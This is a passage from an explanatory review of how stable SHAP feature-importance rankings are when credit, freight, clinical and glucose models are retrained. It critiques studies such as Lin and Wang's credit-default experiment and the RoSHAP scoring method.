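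A second theorem covers features whose importance is small but not zero. Suppose a model has d features and its outputs lie between 0 and 1. If a feature's mean |SHAP| on the extended distribution (the one that shuffling approximates) is at most ε, some function that ignores the feature differs from the model by a mean squared difference below d²ε.

This guarantee is weak for realistic numbers. With 10 features and an importance of 0.001, the bound on the mean squared difference is 0.1, which allows a typical difference of up to 0.32. With 20 features the bound is 0.4, which is uninformative because always predicting 0.5 gives a mean squared difference of at most 0.25. Guaranteeing a typical difference of at most 0.05 with 10 features would require an importance of at most 0.000025. The bound also applies to the shuffled data, so the difference could be larger for real cases if they make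 up only a small part of that data.

The theorems cover interventional SHAP values but not path-dependent ones. A similar result covers Kernel SHAP, with an extra term for its estimation error.

Shuffling can also create impossible cases, such as a tumour with a large radius and a small perimeter, and it counts the model's behaviour on them as part of a feature's importance. A feature that scores highly after shuffling may still be unnecessary for real cases, as D is in the grid. Shuffling is therefore useful for checking whether a feature is safe to drop, but it's a poor way to rank features by how much they matter to actual patients.

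Ordinary training doesn't favor outputs that cancel exactly, so zeros like these probably rarely arise by accident, but someone who wants to hide a feature could create them deliberately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that earlier researchers had similarly used outputs outside the data to make an unfair model look fair. The confidence intervals from Whitehouse and colleagues would not reveal the problem, because their method assumes that mixing values from different cases produces only combinations that occur in the data.

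Bhattacharjee and colleagues also looked at how scientists use mean |SHAP| and list ten examples from recent papers. Most of these papers focused on the top features, and the researchers found that scientists are cautious about using the scores to discard features. The researchers add that there are better methods for discarding features. One simple check is to retrain the model without the feature and compare the two models' accuracy on held-out cases. In the grid, this would show that C matters.

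## Averaged rankings in retrained credit, freight and clinical models

Averaging SHAP values over a dataset doesn't remove errors that all the cases share, so a global feature ranking can still change when a lender or hospital retrains its model. Studies of credit and freight models suggest that the top few positions change much less than the rest.

### A hundred models of credit-card default

In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) used the records of 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan to predict who would default the following month. Nine of the 23 original features were categories, such as repayment status in a given month. They split these into yes-or-no columns, for a total of 79 features.

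Lin and Wang trained 100 XGBoost models with the same settings and ranked the features in each by the sum of their absolute SHAP values. The only difference they report between the models is the random seed. They don't list the settings or say whether the seed also changed which customers were in the training data. Changing only the seed has no effect under XGBoost's default settings, so either the settings included random sampling or the training rows changed too.

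The models were almost equally good at separating defaulters from other customers, with an AUC between 0.774 and 0.781. Their leading features were also similar:

| Feature | Ranks across the 100 models | Models with the feature in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 1st in 96, 2nd in 4 | 100 |
| Payment two months late in September | 1st in 4, 2nd in 93, 3rd in 3 | 100 |
| September bill | 3rd in 56, 4th in 39, 5th in 5 | 100 |
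| Amount paid in September | 3rd in 29, 4th in 49, 5th in 17, lower in 5 | 95 |
| Amount paid in August | 4th in 5, 5th in 46, lower in 49 | 51 |

The first two places hardly changed, but the amount paid in August ranked in the top five only about half the time. The column for customers who used revolving credit in August had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. This column probably has close substitutes. About half of the customers had the same status in each of the six months, so a model could often use the July or September column instead. Features in the middle of a ranking also tend to have similar importance, so a small change can move one past many others.

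The bottom ranks were steady probably because the trees never used those features. For example, the column for payments eight months late in April came last in every model, but only two of the 30,000 customers were that late. If several features have zero importance and the software always lists them in the same order, their ranks will look stable.

Lin and Wang summarise the agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). For m rankings of n features,

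W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

To calculate S, we add up each feature's ranks across the models, subtract the average total from each total, and sum the squared differences. Kendall's W, which is calculated from S, was 0.9775, corresponding to an average Spearman correlation of 0.977 between pairs of models. A feature's rank can change a lot even when the score is this high. If one of 79 features falls from 15th to 61st and the features in between each move up a place, the Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings is still 0.974.

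The credit limit's first place also depends on how Lin and Wang coded the data. The credit limit has a single column, while the September repayment status is spread over about ten. If they had summed those columns' SHAP values for each customer before taking absolute values, repayment status might have ranked first.

Caraker and colleagues used 10,000 customers from the same dataset and kept the 23 original features. The flip rate averaged 4% for correlated pairs but was 16% for two monthly bills with a correlation of 0.95. They present these as results after averaging 25 models. However, 16% is exactly four in 25, so the 16% may instead be the share of single models that disagreed with the majority.

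### Freight models with a new split for every seed

*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* is clearer about what changed between runs. The researchers predicted whether shipments of medicines and test kits would travel by air rather than by truck or ship. Their data had 5,964 shipments and 47 features. Four features were numbers, such as weight and unit price, and the other 43 were yes-or-no columns for destination country and product type.

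Each of the 20 seeds used a new split into training and test shipments, so the training rows, the random choices in training and the 100 shipments explained all changed together. The researchers also used Kernel SHAP with only 400 sampled subsets, which added noise that TreeSHAP would not have. Their scores probably understate how steady a TreeSHAP ranking would be if only the random choices in training changed.

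In an experiment by Caraker and colleagues on breast cancer data, 162 of the 435 feature pairs had flip rates above 10% when each seed had its own split, compared with 102 when the training and test rows stayed fixed. The researchers attribute the difference to the changing test rows, but the training rows changed as well.

In the freight study, the linear model, logistic regression, had the steadiest full ranking, while the tree ensembles had the steadiest top five. The average Spearman correlation between runs was 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.76 to 0.79 for the ensembles. The top-five overlap was 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for the random forest. An overlap of 0.80 would result if two-fifths of the pairs of runs had identical top fives and the rest differed by one feature.

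Two extreme cases with 47 features show how far the two measures can disagree:

| What changes between runs | Average Spearman correlation | Average top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The top five keep their order and the other 42 are shuffled | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| The top ten are shuffled and the other 37 keep their order | 0.99 | 0.35 |

The tree ensembles were more like the first case, because most of the attribution went to the shipment's quantity, unit price, weight and value, and almost none went to many of the country columns.

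Logistic regression fits a separate coefficient for every column, all at once. The stronger a country's tendency towards air or surface transport, the larger its coefficient will usually be, which keeps the full ranking fairly steady. But destinations and product types accounted for much of the importance in this model. If several of them had similar importance around fifth place, they could easily have moved in and out of the top five.

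### Similar accuracy, different features

The researchers also averaged each model's importance scores over the 20 seeds and compared the six types of model. The average top-five overlap was 0.44, or roughly three shared features out of five. Overlap between pairs of models ranged from 0.11 (one shared feature) to 1 (all five). Averaging over more seeds would not remove this disagreement, because the models had learned to use different information. Logistic regression and the two smaller neural networks relied more on destinations and product types, while the tree ensembles and the largest network relied more on the four numeric features. Average accuracy across the six types ranged from 83.3% to 86.8%.

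Each ranking could still be right about its own model. When the researchers replaced a model's top five features with their average values, its predicted probabilities changed by an average of 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for five random features. The disagreement between rankings matters more to a logistics manager who wants to know what determines how goods travel. The researchers recommend acting on features that rank near the top in every model, such as quantity and whether the destination is Nigeria. This is a sensible precaution, but a low ranking in the least accurate model can rule out a feature that the better models rely on.

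In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) found a similar pattern across 24 datasets. Models of the same type agreed strongly about which features mattered, but tree-based and linear models agreed much less with each other, even when their predictions were equivalent. Agreement among 100 XGBoost models is therefore stronger evidence of which features XGBoost relies on than of which features matter in the real world.

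### Blood pressure at the top and at the bottom

In *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Matijevic and Yau (2026) trained neural networks with two hidden layers, rather than tree models, on bootstrap samples of patient data. One dataset, from the Framingham Heart Study, had 4,434 people and six features for predicting coronary heart disease. Diastolic and systolic blood pressure were the two most important features in one network but ranked at the bottom in some of the others.

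Matijevic and Yau conclude that averaging the networks' predictions makes the result harder to interpret. But, as in the earlier loan example, a doctor can explain the averaged prediction by averaging each feature's SHAP values across the networks, even if the networks disagree.

Their alternative is a single network, trained with a penalty for departing from the predictions of the bootstrap networks. On the Framingham data, its predictions differed from the bootstrap median by 0.057 on average, compared with 0.088 for an ordinary network. The two networks' SHAP values were similar, but this doesn't establish that the new network's explanations would stay the same if they retrained it on other patients.

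Tree models may be steadier than these networks. On the breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues found flip rates above 10% in 87% of feature pairs for neural networks and 37% for XGBoost. Most of the networks' instability came from retraining, since only 11% of pairs were unstable when the researchers kept one network and redrew the background rows.

Clinical tree models can still have unstable rankings. *Machine Learning for Sensor Analytics* compared TreeSHAP rankings for glucose models trained on different parts of the data and found average Spearman correlations of 0.68 for CatBoost, 0.65 for a random forest, 0.58 for LightGBM and 0.49 for XGBoost. But recent glucose readings, active insulin, the time of day and recent carbohydrates stayed among the leading features. CatBoost's advantage may not carry over to other data. In the breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues counted 160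 unstable pairs for CatBoost, 162 for XGBoost and 183 for LightGBM.

*A hybrid ML-PBPK digital twin framework for clinically interpretable readmission risk* reports a more reassuring result for an XGBoost model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital. The top five features were present in 98.3% of bootstrap runs, though this figure doesn't show whether their order stayed the same.

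### RoSHAP: scoring size and steadiness together

An analyst can also look at how a feature's importance varies across many retrained models, instead of comparing rankings. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* for all models that predict well, and used the method to study which genes predict the amount of HIV in a patient. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, reduce each feature's distribution of importance to one score.

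Their method trains a model on a bootstrap sample, computes SHAP values for the rows left out, and adds up each feature's absolute values. It repeats this many times, which gives a set of totals for every feature. The score for feature j is

RoSHAPⱼ = (1 − P₀ⱼ) × mⱼ² / sⱼ

P₀ⱼ is the share of runs in which the total is zero, mⱼ is the median of the other totals, and sⱼ is the standard deviation of all the totals. A feature scores well if the models use it often and its totals are large and similar across runs.

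This can lower the scores of important features that have close substitutes. Suppose half the models give a tumour's radius a total of 18 and its perimeter 2, and the other half do the reverse. Each feature has a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 8, so each scores 12.5. If smoothness has a median of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, it scores 25 and ranks first, even though radius and perimeter together total 20 in every model, four times smoothness's median.

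Xiang and colleagues tested RoSHAP on simulated data with 600 rows and 1,000 features, ten of which were related to the outcome. They used XGBoost and compared RoSHAP with SHAP values from a single model.

| | RoSHAP, 1,000 runs | RoSHAP, 10 runs | SHAP, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real features in the top 12 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Rank of the lowest real feature | 85 | 317 | 670 |

The paper's text credits the single run with four real features in the top 12, but its table lists a fifth in 12th place.

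This comparison doesn't establish that the formula helps. RoSHAP used at least ten models and its competitor used one, so the gain may come from combining models. A fairer test would have compared RoSHAP with a ranking of the features by their average importance over the same runs. The single run also looks unusual, because it gave no importance to the strongest real feature, although that feature's total was never zero in the 1,000 bootstrap runs.

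RoSHAP takes absolute values before combining the models, so a noise feature that trees use in every run, like the Titanic passenger ID, could score highly. The simulation wouldn't reveal this problem, because its noise features had about as many distinct values as the real ones.

Xiang and colleagues also prove that a feature's total is approximately normally distributed in large samples, and they use this to justify doing fewer runs. The proof assumes that the SHAP values of different rows are independent. This assumption can fail, because if a model never splits on a feature, that feature's SHAP value is zero for every row. Two strong features still had nearly normal totals in the simulation, so the approximation may still work when models use a feature consistently.

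On real data, the researchers measured how well models predicted using only the top-ranked features. With gene data from 72 leukaemia patients, models using RoSHAP's selections predicted accurately. On a dataset of molecules, all the selection methods performed about equally well. These tests don't measure whether RoSHAP would produce the same ranking from a new sample of patients or molecules.

### Are averages steadier than single explanations?

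Lin and Wang warn lenders against giving customers a reason based on a feature with an unstable rank. However, they measured only global rankings, and a refusal notice explains a single prediction. The top two features were the same in 97 of their 100 models, but that figure doesn't measure how often an individual customer's top two would change.

Caraker and colleagues, by contrast, report how often explanations of single predictions changed across 25 models, but not how often the global ranking did. For 72% of refused applicants in their simulated loan data, the top two reasons for refusal depended on which model was used. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023) also measured changes in the top five features for single predictions, after adding noise to credit data and retraining. These features generally changed less in random forests than in single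 trees, though the researchers call these results preliminary.

*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* measured both kinds of stability, but for one neural network that the researchers did not retrain. Increasing the background from 100 to 1,000 rows reduced the variance of the SHAP values for age by 93% and raised the average overlap between global rankings, calculated within each quarter of the list, from 0.87 to 0.92. Variance and overlap are on different scales, so we can't use these figures to judge which kind of explanation was steadier. As in the credit-card study, the top and bottom of the ranking changed less than the middle.

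*A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring* (2025) sets out a framework for assessing how stable explanations of credit models are, both for whole datasets and for single predictions. It includes sequential rank agreement, which compares rankings down to successive depths, and a separate measure for explanations of single predictions. Scores on different measures can't be compared directly.

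In the freight study, the explanation of one shipment to Nigeria varied less across the six types of model than the global ranking did. The destination had the largest positive SHAP value in every model, although the models' global top fives often differed. This was one selected shipment, and every model was almost certain that it would go by air.

The claim that averages are steadier than single explanations therefore rests on less direct evidence, mainly the variance formula and comparisons between studies that used different models and measures. Lin and Wang's 100 models would be enough to test it directly. For each pair of models, an analyst could measure the overlap between the top five features in the two global rankings, do the same for each customer's rankings, and compare the averages.
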